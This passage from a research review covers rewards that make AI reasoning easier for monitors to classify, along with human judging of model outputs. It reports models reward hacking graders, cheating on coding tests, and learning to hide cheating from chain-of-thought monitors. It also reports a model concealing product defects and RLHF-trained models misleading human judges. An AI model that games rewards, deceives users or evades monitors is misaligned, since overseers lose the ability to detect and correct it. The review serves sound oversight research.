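Such penalties could also make outputs more alike. Overseers can disagree about a precise date or an unusual argument, but they may all give a vague answer a similar middling score. The factual summaries that lost their numbers illustrate this risk, although the penalty didn't cause the loss, since generators trained on single reward models dropped the numbers too. None of these experiments directly measured how much variety the penalty removes.

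### Adding a few true answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested more varied overseers. They trained a small Qwen model on grade-school mathematics by asking an evaluator whether each answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes". At first, the model acted as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% but collapsed with much longer training, while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and to insert phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

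They then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the model itself and frozen models from three other families. They didn't explicitly penalise spread, but averaging logarithms penalises disagreement. The logarithms of three scores of 0.99 and one of 0.01 average −1.16, which is worse than the −0.69 from four scores of 0.5. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The generator had found patterns of empty reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

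Outside evidence worked better. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the true answer on 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. Egashira and colleagues needed far more help, since their generator collapsed unless a perfect checker replaced the flawed one at every other step.

The logarithm may explain part of the difference. If a trick raises the evaluator's score from 0.90 to 0.99 on an ordinary problem, it adds about 0.1 to the reward. If the evaluator can see the true answer and gives a wrong one a score of 0.0001, the reward is about −9.2, so one such problem in a hundred could roughly cancel the gain. Rentschler and Roberts did not test this explanation, and they used problems whose answers were already known. On harder work, a developer would have to pay experts to establish the true answers, but might need those answers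 for only a small share of the outputs.

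## Can written reasoning be trained to be easier for a monitor to classify?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. A *monitor* is an overseer that reads this reasoning, usually to classify the model's behaviour rather than its answer. For example, it may judge whether the model did the task honestly or exploited a loophole. *Monitorability* is how reliably a monitor can make such judgements from the reasoning.

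*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why reasoning might reveal misbehaviour. On hard tasks, a model may have to write its steps down, because the usual architecture can carry out a long series of steps only by passing intermediate results through the text. On easier tasks, it often writes its steps down even though it doesn't need to. Developers of reasoning models often reward only the final output, so the reasoning is under no direct pressure to look good and may contain things that would lower the model's reward if they appeared in the output.

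This makes the chain of thought unusually good evidence, and training it could either improve the evidence or spoil it.

### Cleared, correctly judged or informative

A developer could reward reasoning when the monitor clears the model of misbehaviour. Like any reward for acceptance, this rewards cheating that the monitor misses as much as honest work. Alternatively, the developer could give the reasoning +1 when the monitor's verdict is correct and −1 when it is wrong. As with the signed margin, open cheating then gets the same reward as honest work, and someone has to know which outputs were cheats in order to assign the reward.

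The label-free reward from Anwar and colleagues needs neither a monitor nor this knowledge. It pays for reasoning that makes the output predictable. The quantity behind it is the *conditional mutual information* I(O; Z | X), which measures how much the reasoning Z reduces uncertainty about the output O for a reader who already knows the prompt X. To estimate it, the model makes 16 attempts at each prompt x. Attempt i consists of reasoning z_i and an output o_i, and its estimate is

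Î_i = log π(o_i | z_i, x) − log [ (1/16) × Σ_k π(o_i | z_k, x) ].

Here π(o_i | z_i, x) is the probability the model gives to the output after the reasoning that came before it. The sum runs over the reasoning from all 16 attempts at the prompt, so the second term is the log of the same output's average probability when it follows each attempt's reasoning.

Suppose there are only four attempts. An output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the reasoning from the other three attempts. The average is 0.25, so the estimate is log(0.8/0.25), or about 1.16. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after all four, the estimate would be 0, because the reasoning made no difference to what the model did. With 16 attempts, the estimate can't exceed log 16, about 2.77, however informative the reasoning is. Anwar and colleagues divide the estimate by the length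 of the output, multiply it by a constant and cap the result.

### Why information isn't enough

Let Y be the property that the monitor has to judge, such as whether a program cheats. If Y depends only on the prompt and the output, the information splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

The information that written reasoning carries about the output has two parts, one about cheating and one about everything else in the output. Neither part can be negative, so reasoning that carries no information about the output carries none about cheating, and even a perfect monitor gains nothing by reading it. Anwar and colleagues also prove that the accuracy such a monitor gains over one that sees only the prompt is at most √(2 × I(Y; Z | X)), where I(Y; Z | X) is the information the reasoning adds about cheating once the prompt is known, measured using natural logarithms.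 If that value is 0.02, the gain is at most 20 percentage points.

To help a monitor, a model's reasoning must carry information about the output, but that information may be irrelevant to what the monitor is looking for. Suppose half of a model's programs cheat, and its reasoning reveals only whether a program will use a loop or a recursive function. If cheating and honest programs use loops equally often, the reasoning makes the output much more predictable, but a monitor looking for cheating is still right only half the time.

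A real monitor can also fail to use information that the reasoning contains. It may misinterpret what the reasoning implies about the output, which Anwar and colleagues call the *information gap*. Or it may correctly predict what the model will do but fail to classify it as misbehaviour, which they call *elicitation error*. They expect elicitation error to cause most failures with current models. The information reward doesn't address elicitation error, because the estimate depends on what the trained model can predict from its own reasoning, not on how anyone else interprets that reasoning.

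### What happened when models were rewarded for being cleared

Anwar and colleagues compared the rewards in three settings, each with a deliberate loophole:

- In *coding*, the model wrote short Python programs and earned a reward if they passed two tests it could see. A third, hidden test caught programs written to fit only the visible ones.
- In *mathematics*, the problems were hard, and the marking program accepted any negative number as well as the right answer.
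- In *formalisation*, the model translated theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It earned a reward if the translation compiled, even if the translation stated something trivial.

The generator and the monitor were both 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. The researchers gave the coding model examples of cheating before training and the mathematics model hints, so that both would explore the loopholes.

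The monitor's accuracy fell sharply in mathematics and formalisation even when models were rewarded only for the task. Adding a reward for being cleared by the monitor reduced its accuracy further in all three settings. The coding model cheated less for about 400 steps, then resumed cheating once the monitor no longer detected it. Rewarding a model for being cleared can therefore teach it to conceal misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

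Adding the information reward to the other two rewards kept the monitor's accuracy high. The coding model stopped cheating, the formalisation model cheated much less, and the mathematics model did not cheat at any point. In coding and mathematics, the monitor's final accuracy was close to what the researchers got by rewarding correct verdicts.

Another language model then rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for *reasoning coverage*, meaning how completely it sets out the steps that lead to the output.

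| Rewards | Coding | Mathematics | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and clearance | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, clearance and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

The same model rated how easily a person could follow the text, and every average was above 3.9, so reasoning can be readable and still mislead the monitor. Coverage ratings don't reliably indicate the monitor's accuracy either. In mathematics, the clearance reward raised coverage from 2.13 to 3.27 but made the monitor less accurate, which suggests that the rater scored the reasoning as complete for much the same reasons that the monitor classified it as innocent.

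The weaker result in formalisation fits the theory. In coding, when the model was under pressure to be cleared, the information estimate and the monitor's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.93. In formalisation the correlation was −0.1, so the information that the reward added may have had little to do with cheating.

### Telling the model how the reward works

A model could exploit the information reward by copying its answer into its reasoning, which would make the answer predictable without explaining anything. The smaller models didn't do this, possibly because they didn't know how the reward worked. Anwar and colleagues therefore trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on difficult science questions with three prompts: an ordinary one, one stating that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable, and one describing the estimator and how to exploit it.

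| Prompt | Information estimate | Reasoning with two or more copies of the answer | Openly gaming the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.051 | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| General hint | 0.064 | 55.1% | 0.9% |
| Full description | 0.058 | 26.0% | 1.1% |

The hints made copying far more common, but the copies received little reward. If all 16 attempts reach the same answer, the other attempts' reasoning predicts it too, so repeating it doesn't raise the estimate. To exploit the reward effectively, a model would have to vary its answers between attempts and make each answer predictable only from that attempt's reasoning. It can't coordinate the attempts this way because it writes them separately.

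The researchers' conclusion that current models don't seem to game the reward is mostly fair, but the estimate was about a quarter higher with the general hint than with the ordinary prompt. The last column also includes only cases in which a judge saw the model deliberately trying to exploit the grading, so it would exclude a model that tried to without saying so.

### Training the reasoning without a monitor

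In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) changed the information reward in two ways and used it in a separate stage of training, with no task reward and no monitor.

Researchers focused on improving the least informative reasoning, using what they call a *lower-tail* objective. Average clarity can rise because already clear reasoning gets clearer, which doesn't help in the cases where a monitor is most likely to be fooled. So they capped the rewards within each group of attempts at the 75th percentile. If the cap is 0.3, rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 become 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and the model gains nothing by improving its best attempt.

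They also limited how far training could change the model's outputs after a given piece of reasoning. Without such a limit, a model could make its reasoning more informative by giving old phrases new private meanings that a monitor could not decode. The limit is on the χ² divergence between the old and new output probabilities, given the same prompt and reasoning. If q is an output's old probability and p its new one, this divergence is the sum of p²/q over all outputs, minus 1.

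For example, suppose a certain plan used to lead to an honest program 90% of the time and a cheat 10% of the time. Moving to 80% and 20% gives a divergence of 0.11. Moving to 50% and 50% gives 1.78, far over the limit of 0.4 used for coding. The model can freely change how often it writes each plan, but each plan must still lead to roughly the same mix of honest programs and cheats as before.

Monitorability can then improve in two ways, and the objective doesn't favour either. In *revelation*, the model behaves as before, but its reasoning now shows that behaviour. In *replacement*, the model shifts to a different combination of reasoning and behaviour. For instance, a model that used to write a misleading plan and then cheat might instead write a detailed plan and then a working program.

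The researchers tested the method on a coding model that had learned to cheat while a monitor cleared it. They compared several kinds of further training.

| Further training | Cheats | Solves the problem | Cheats detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Full method without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
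| Average instead of lower tail | 25.6% | 34.0% | 47.7% | 13.8% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Training without the limit gives the best detection rate, but it causes so many false alarms that the monitor is hard to use. Out of 1,000 programs, the monitor would flag roughly 240, and only about a quarter of those would be cheats. With the full method, it would flag about 130, and more than three quarters would be cheats. The model trained without the limit also solved fewer than half as many problems.

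The training lengthened the reasoning from about 53 tokens (word fragments) to 237, which could itself have made cheating easier to catch. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found across a range of models in *Monitoring Monitorability* that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. But when training rewarded only length until the reasoning was similarly long, the monitor still caught only 3.9% of cheats.

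Most of the benefit came from the model replacing cheats with correct programs. The extra training cut the number of cheats that the monitor missed from about 851 to about 167 per 1,000 programs. If the model had cheated less but the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of cheats, the number would have been about 262, so better detection explains a fairly small part of the fall. The researchers confirmed this by giving the new reasoning to the model from before the extra training, which turned it into correct programs. The model could already carry out such plans, and the training taught it to write them.

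This is good news about the coding model, but it depends on the model having an honest alternative available. Replacement would not help on a task where the model could only cheat.

The limit keeps a model close to its earlier behavior, which is a drawback when that behavior is the problem. In another test, GPT-OSS-120B had learned from synthetic documents to hide product defects from customers and to keep that intention out of its reasoning. The full method reduced outright denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of cases with a defect, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%. But without the limit, the model disclosed every defect.

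Anwar and colleagues also trained a model that nobody had made deceptive. They gave it harmful prompts from three sets, and two monitors read part of its reasoning and predicted whether its answer would be safe. The table gives the stronger monitor's results. Balanced accuracy averages the monitor's accuracy on safe answers and its accuracy on unsafe answers, so guessing scores 50%.

| Prompts | Unsafe answers, before and after | Monitor's balanced accuracy before | After the full method | After a reward for length |
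|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 25.7%, 19.0% | 63.8% | 74.6% | 58.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 31.1%, 22.4% | 68.1% | 73.4% | 64.7% |
| SORRY-Bench | 21.9%, 22.8% | 64.5% | 69.8% | 61.4% |

The reasoning became slightly shorter in all three cases. On SORRY-Bench, the model gave unsafe answers about as often as before, so safer behaviour alone can't explain the monitor's improvement. The monitor improved partly because the model less often wrote a plan to comply with a harmful request and then didn't comply, which had misled the monitor. But an accuracy of 70% to 75% is far too low for a monitor to decide such cases by itself.

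### Rewarding the monitor for being right

The most natural approach is to reward the model when the monitor reaches a correct verdict. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable*, MacDermott and colleagues tried this in 2025 and found only limited and inconsistent gains. One possible reason is that a verdict is a single bit, so it gives the model little information about how to change its reasoning.

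Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, a study from Yale University, had more success with a related reward. They created pairs of prompts that differ only in an added *intervention*, which might be a piece of evidence, a suggested answer, or pressure to deceive someone or to underperform on a test. Each intervention has a target outcome, such as giving the suggested answer. The monitor reads the reasoning and decides whether it cites the intervention as a reason and commits to the target outcome. The rewards are:

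| | Monitor says yes | Monitor says no |
|---|---|---|
| **Target outcome occurs** | +4 | −2 |
| **Target outcome doesn't occur** | −2 | 0 |

Under this reward, a model scores highest by following the intervention and saying so. When the intervention is pressure to deceive, openly giving in earns 4 points and resisting earns none. The reward can therefore make a model's deception easier to detect but more frequent, so a developer who used it would need other training to discourage deception.

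The researchers compared reinforcement learning on these rewards with two methods that use a copy of the original model as a teacher. The teacher is told to make the role of the intervention clear, but the model being trained doesn't see these instructions. In one method, the teacher writes example answers, the researchers screen them, and the model learns to imitate them. In the other, the model writes its own answers, and the teacher guides only the reasoning, word by word.

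The experiments covered 27 combinations of method, model and monitor, using three models and three monitors, with each combination tested on 12 tasks. The main measure of monitorability rose in all 27, by 0.01 to 30.5 points out of 100. Reinforcement learning produced the largest gain, in a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters.

One example concerns an app that advertises privacy but collects its users' data. According to the prompt, downloads may suffer if the marketing doesn't mention privacy. The original model rejected the deception in its reasoning but still promoted the app as private in its answer. After any of the three kinds of training, the answer still promoted privacy, but the reasoning cited the pressure for downloads as the reason. The training revealed the motive without improving the behaviour, so it helps only if someone acts on the monitor's report.

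### How often does the monitor catch what the intervention caused?

The success of this training is hard to measure because a model might have done the same thing without the intervention. Suppose the target outcome occurs in 60% of runs with the intervention and 30% of runs without it. Suppose also that when the intervention is present and the outcome occurs, the monitor detects the intervention's influence 60% of the time. Those detections may include runs where the outcome would have occurred anyway. Fu and colleagues ask about *causal recall*, which is the share of the outcomes caused by the intervention that the monitor detects.

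Suppose the outcome occurs in 60 of 100 runs with the intervention, and the monitor flags 36 of those 60. Only about 30 of the 60 would have had the outcome anyway, so the intervention caused it in at least 30. If it did so in exactly 30, the monitor might have flagged all of them, for a causal recall of 1. Or it might have flagged all 30 runs that would have had the outcome anyway and only 6 of the runs where the intervention caused it, for a causal recall of 0.2. The data are consistent with both possibilities.

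In general, let p₁ and p₀ be the outcome rates with and without the intervention, let t be the observed detection rate, and let R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁. If p₁ is greater than p₀, causal recall lies between

max(0, (t + R − 1)/R) and min(1, t/R).

In the example, R = 0.5, so the formulas give a lower limit of 0.2 and an upper limit of 1 (0.6/0.5 is above 1, so it is capped). The upper limit is the measure Guan and colleagues proposed, so this monitor would have received a perfect score on it. The two limits are equal when the outcome never occurs without the intervention, which is a good reason to design tests that way. More data alone doesn't close the gap between them.

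The choice of limit can reverse a conclusion. On one set of logic questions, word-by-word guidance raised a model's score by 12.5 points when measured by the upper limit but lowered it by 6.2 points when measured by the lower one. Across all tasks, though, 26 of the 27 combinations improved even with the lower limit. Fu and colleagues point out that higher scores don't prove that causal recall rose, since it could have moved in either direction between the limits. They also didn't test models that were trying to avoid detection.

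### Teaching a model to describe its reward

The Yale method assumes that the developer knows which influences to look for. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) studies the case where the developer doesn't know what has gone wrong. Yan and Hewitt deliberately gave models faulty rewards for exceeding a word limit stated in the prompt, for preferring answers from one company's model, and for writing programs that pass some tests and fail others. The models learned to do these things, but their reasoning was still about what the prompt had asked for. The monitor caught only 18% of cases on average, even though no one had rewarded or penalised anything in the reasoning.

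Yan and Hewitt's remedy, *reward description training*, takes two training runs:

1. Train the model on the faulty reward as usual and keep a sample of its outputs with their rewards.
2. Show another language model the outputs for five prompts on which the rewards varied most, and have it propose eight descriptions of what the reward favours.
3. Keep the description that does most to raise an untrained model's reward when the prompt includes it.
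4. Start again from the untrained model. Put the description in the prompt for half of the attempts, and train the model to produce the high-scoring reasoning and outputs without it.

Detection rose from 18% to 85%, with the models now writing things such as "We need to produce buggy solution". They misbehaved almost as often as before, in 79% of cases compared with 87%, so detection again rose mostly because the models revealed their misbehavior.

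False alarms also increased. Some were false alarms only by definition. For example, a program written to fail a few tests that instead failed all of them didn't count as exploiting the reward, even though the monitor had correctly identified the intention. Others were real mistakes. When the researchers applied the same method to models trained on a sound reward for judging answers, the models wrote that they should stay close to a tie regardless of quality. The monitor flagged this as suspicious, but it was the right approach because human raters had found the answers equally good.

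A developer might find the description more useful than the second training run, because a developer who reads that a reward favours one company's answers regardless of quality can fix the reward.

### Should developers put any pressure on reasoning?

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalized it when a monitor detected signs of cheating in its reasoning. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) recounts that the model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning. The OpenAI researchers advised developers to train only on outputs, not on the chain of thought.

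The argument behind this advice predates the experiment. Training against a detector of bad thoughts rewards a model both for having fewer of them and for having ones that the detector misses. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on the tools used to inspect a model's thinking "The Most Forbidden Technique", because it ruins the developer's means of detecting problems.

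*When should we train against a scheming monitor* gives a numerical example of the risk in training against a monitor. Suppose a training process would yield an aligned model 60% of the time, a schemer that a monitor can catch 30% of the time, and a schemer that it can't catch 10% of the time. If further training removes every schemer the monitor catches and changes nothing else, the chance of an aligned model rises to 86%, but the chance of an undetectable schemer also rises, from 10% to 14%. Without that training, the monitor would at least have warned the developer in 30% of cases. The example leaves out the possibility that penalising some misbehaviour teaches a model to behave well more generally, and much of the disagreement is about how likely that is.

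*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) showed that reasoning can become less revealing even when a model is trained only on its outputs. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalise and write safe-looking reasoning too. And if safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to safe-looking outputs, rewarding the outputs also reinforces that reasoning. In contrast, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers sometimes makes reasoning easier to monitor, though this depends strongly on the training data.

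Developers have also put pressure on reasoning by accident. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that it had graded the reasoning of several models during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability but kept its policy of avoiding such grading, because it expects that enough pressure would reduce monitorability. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and the same error affected two other models. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* found that many developers of open-weight models don't say how much pressure they apply.

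If some pressure is hard to avoid, a developer might do better to choose it deliberately. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that all training applies pressure to some stand-in for good behaviour. He sees no reason in principle to allow this for outputs and forbid it for a model's internal workings, and thinks the question should be settled by experiment. Korbak and colleagues, who urge developers to protect monitorability, also allow exceptions. They think supervising reasoning could plausibly make models substantially better aligned, though this is far from clear, and they say a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in return.

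The experiments suggest that both sides are partly right, because "training the reasoning" covers very different rewards. Rewarding clearance had the effect critics predicted in Baker and colleagues' experiment and in all three settings that Anwar and colleagues tried. Critics have less evidence against the information reward, which contains no verdict to evade, but it has been tested much less than they would want. The models had at most 120 billion parameters, the monitors stayed fixed, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open whether the gains would survive further training or a determined attempt at evasion. It also warns that the newest models can do more without writing anything down. If a model can misbehave without written reasoning, the misbehaviour stays visible only if the model still writes its reasoning down out of habit.

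A practical advantage of training with the information reward alone, rather than rewarding correct verdicts, is that the developer can still use every monitor to check whether the training worked. A monitor used in training becomes a poor test of the result, since the model may have adapted to that monitor in particular. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* therefore recommends using some measures of good behaviour for training and reserving others for evaluation.

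## Do people judge such outputs more accurately, or only more confidently?

Much of the evidence so far comes from models acting as overseers. Developers often use these models in place of people, so they need to know whether text that a small model can check easily is also easy for a person to check. Few experiments have tested this. Most of them recorded whether people's verdicts were right, and only some recorded how confident people were.

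### Solutions judged in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues ran the most direct test. In their main study, the 75 paid judges marked solutions from the starting model, the prover trained only for correctness, and the helpful prover at the end of each round of the game. Each judge saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions from each source, so accepting everything would score about 50%. Judges couldn't use a calculator or scratch paper, had to guess if their 45 seconds ran out, and got no feedback on their verdicts. The researchers collected 15,983 verdicts and excluded four judges who did no better than chance.

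When a model was trained only for correctness, people became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. Over the rounds of the prover-verifier game, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but they ended up judging these only about as well as the starting model's. The game let the prover solve more problems without its solutions ending up harder to check than before training.

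Kirchner and colleagues report judges' average accuracy over right and wrong solutions together, which can rise even when judges accept more wrong solutions. Suppose judges accept 80 of 100 right solutions and 40 of 100 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 70%. Their accuracy rises to 75% if they go on to accept 80 right solutions and 30 wrong ones, but also if they accept 98 right solutions and 48 wrong ones. The judges answered only "true" or "false", so the study can't show whether they became more confident. The reported times cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show whether people rushed the incorrect ones.

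The wrong solutions in the main study were the helpful prover's honest mistakes. The researchers had earlier tested whether people could catch deliberate mistakes by showing the sneaky prover's solutions to 10 judges, with a limit of one minute each. Judges labelled a fairly high share of these solutions correctly, but the share fell over the rounds, which fits the finding that the sneaky prover's errors became subtler.

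However, this was a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed. The judges went through the solutions from the earliest round to the latest over about a month. They may have become tired or careless by the later rounds, which would also lower their accuracy. The paper's abstract reports the fall in accuracy alongside the main results without this caveat.

The pilot also produced the finding that people judged solutions about equally well throughout training on the verifier's score alone. The solutions could still have become harder to check, if judges were getting better at the task with practice.

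### When approval was the reward

An earlier experiment found that training made people much worse at judging. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually trains a generator against a model that predicts human approval. They used two tasks:

- In *question answering*, the generator chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens.
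- In *programming*, the generator wrote a solution to a difficult problem. Ten students with Python experience had 10 minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. For 250 problems per task, the judges assessed outputs from before and after training. People's verdicts changed after training, although the generator's true accuracy barely did.

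| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last row covers only problems that the generator got wrong both before and after training, so harder problems can't explain the increase. Lazy judging can't explain it either, since the programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

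The trained programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so judges relied more on tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

After the AI was trained, judges also accepted more wrong arguments with 100% confidence and more wrong programs with 75% confidence. The way the programming judges were paid makes these figures hard to interpret. A verdict at 100% confidence earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, a verdict at 75% confidence earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" always earned $2. A judge with no idea whether a program worked could expect to earn $5 on average by claiming 100% confidence, $3 by claiming 75%, and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage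 "unsure" verdicts, and they warn against reading the stated confidence levels as true probabilities.

They also trained generators on true correctness, and judges then accepted wrong outputs far less often than after training for approval. On the reading questions, the arguments were generally unconvincing and led judges to answer "unsure". On the programs, judges became more confident and better calibrated. This is a better result than Kirchner and colleagues got from training for correctness alone, so the effect may depend on the task or the length of training.

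### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined the code behind these results and found that the training program had cut the passages to fit a short limit. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified 86% to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to determine the answer. The reward models didn't see the passages at all. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the generator gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

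They then ran the general-reward version with full passages, a newer model and some other changes. The generator's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, the generator learned little beyond guessing. The programming task had a milder form of the problem, since the program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. A tight limit on solution length may also have encouraged dense code that was harder to read.

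Wen and colleagues told the critics that limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators realistically have limited information too. But their paper doesn't mention the cut passages and describes the training as standard practice, so the critics have the stronger argument on that point. However, the critics repeated only one of the three settings and didn't rerun the human tests. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

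The human results still show how people respond to outputs trained in this way. In most of the question-answering examples, the generator couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so the main way left to raise the reward was to argue more persuasively. The judges were misled even though they had the passage, probably because three minutes is too short to read it properly. These results are a poor guide to ordinary RLHF, but a better one to problems too hard for both the generator and its overseer.

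*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, but the model also used more misleading language. On political questions, for example, it used more weasel words and empty rhetoric. Satisfaction ratings can't show whether these answers led anyone to a wrong verdict.

Training that penalises persuasive errors may help people judge outputs more accurately. In a small test of one such method, LACIE, people accepted far fewer of the model's wrong answers after it was trained and rejected about as many right ones as before.

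### Preferred formats and accurate verdicts

Developers often ask people which explanations they find most helpful, but those may not be the ones that help them judge best. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting a solution. GPT-5 wrote solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in all six formats. The researchers kept 27 problems for which all six solutions were correct, then planted a single error in some of the solutions to nine of them.

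Fifty students looked for errors in a mix of altered and unaltered solutions. They rated other solutions for ease of understanding and for how much they would rely on them. At the end, they chose the format they had found most helpful overall.

| Format | Chosen as most helpful | False alarms on correct solutions | Errors noticed | Errors located, of those where a step was picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
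| Direct answer | 3 | 3 of 24 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 |
| Step by step | 11 | 2 of 26 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 |
| Several attempts and a vote | 0 | 13 of 104 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 5 of 26 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 |
| Series of smaller problems | 11 | 5 of 24 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 |
| General template, then solution | 7 | 4 of 23 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 |

(The other five students saw no difference.)

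Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer more structured formats, but that plain step-by-step solutions are better for checking. The clearest evidence is in the last column. Students nearly always found the faulty step in a step-by-step solution, but found it only 12 times out of 21 when the solution began with a plan. The format itself could explain part of that gap, since a mistake in a plan carries over into the solution and a student might reasonably pick either place.

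The rest of the evidence is weaker. The plan format won the vote by only 13 to 11. The false-alarm rate was 21% for the series of smaller problems and 8% for step-by-step solutions, but those rates represent only five cases and two. If the formats were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Students noticed between 92% and 96% of errors in every format, and the step-by-step format had the lowest rate. The design may partly explain these high rates, because each student saw the same problem in all six formats and could spot an error when one version differed from the others.

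Step-by-step solutions also received the highest average ratings for ease of understanding (4.12 out of 5) and reliance (4.04). The solutions that students rated for reliance were all correct, because the researchers planted errors only in the problems for the error-finding task. Researchers would need the same ratings for wrong solutions to find out whether a format causes misplaced trust.

### Ease of reading and the feeling of understanding

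People can mistake familiarity or ease for understanding. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks, and found that the ratings fell after people tried to write out how each one works. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found that people were more likely to judge a simple statement true if its colour made it easy to read.

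Neither experiment used AI-written text, but both suggest how a clear solution could lead judges to make confident errors. Someone could follow every sentence of the wrong solution about painting the flat, and feel sure it was right, without dividing 1,150 by 400. Asking people to redo one important step before judging a solution might remove that false confidence, though it would take longer.

Current models often write prose that is hard to read, which creates a different problem for judges. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) examined conversations, coding sessions and essays from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier. It counted features that earlier research had linked to slow or difficult reading, including long strings of nouns, words far from the words they depend on, nouns turned into verbs (as in "calendar it"), and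 lifeless subjects given verbs meant for living things.

All nine models used more unusual word sequences than human writers and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs meant for living things. The researchers also paraphrased the models' sentences by translating them into Japanese and back. The paraphrases kept roughly the same content, but most of the difficult features became less common, so the models could have said much the same thing more simply. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, so newer models aren't always worse.

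Clark and colleagues suspect that training for correct answers, combined with pressure to save space, favours dense writing. To test the effect of pressure to save space, they trained a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences, with a penalty for length. The model came to prefer shorter constructions, such as leaving out an optional "that", and also used them in similar phrases it hadn't seen in training. Without a penalty for drifting from its original language, it chose the shorter form almost every time, whereas people vary their choice with the context. This shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar, but not that such a penalty caused the style of any frontier model.

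*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used a broader measure, and its results suggest a smaller problem. The measure was a standard readability formula for Spanish, in which higher scores mean easier text. On simple questions, legal experts' answers scored 52.5 and the models' answers 42.8. On complex questions, the gap almost disappeared.

Neither study asked anyone to judge the text, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. Difficult prose probably slows people down, which would make them less accurate under a time limit. It might also make them more suspicious, in which case smoother prose could lead them to accept more errors as well as more right answers.

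### What to measure in people

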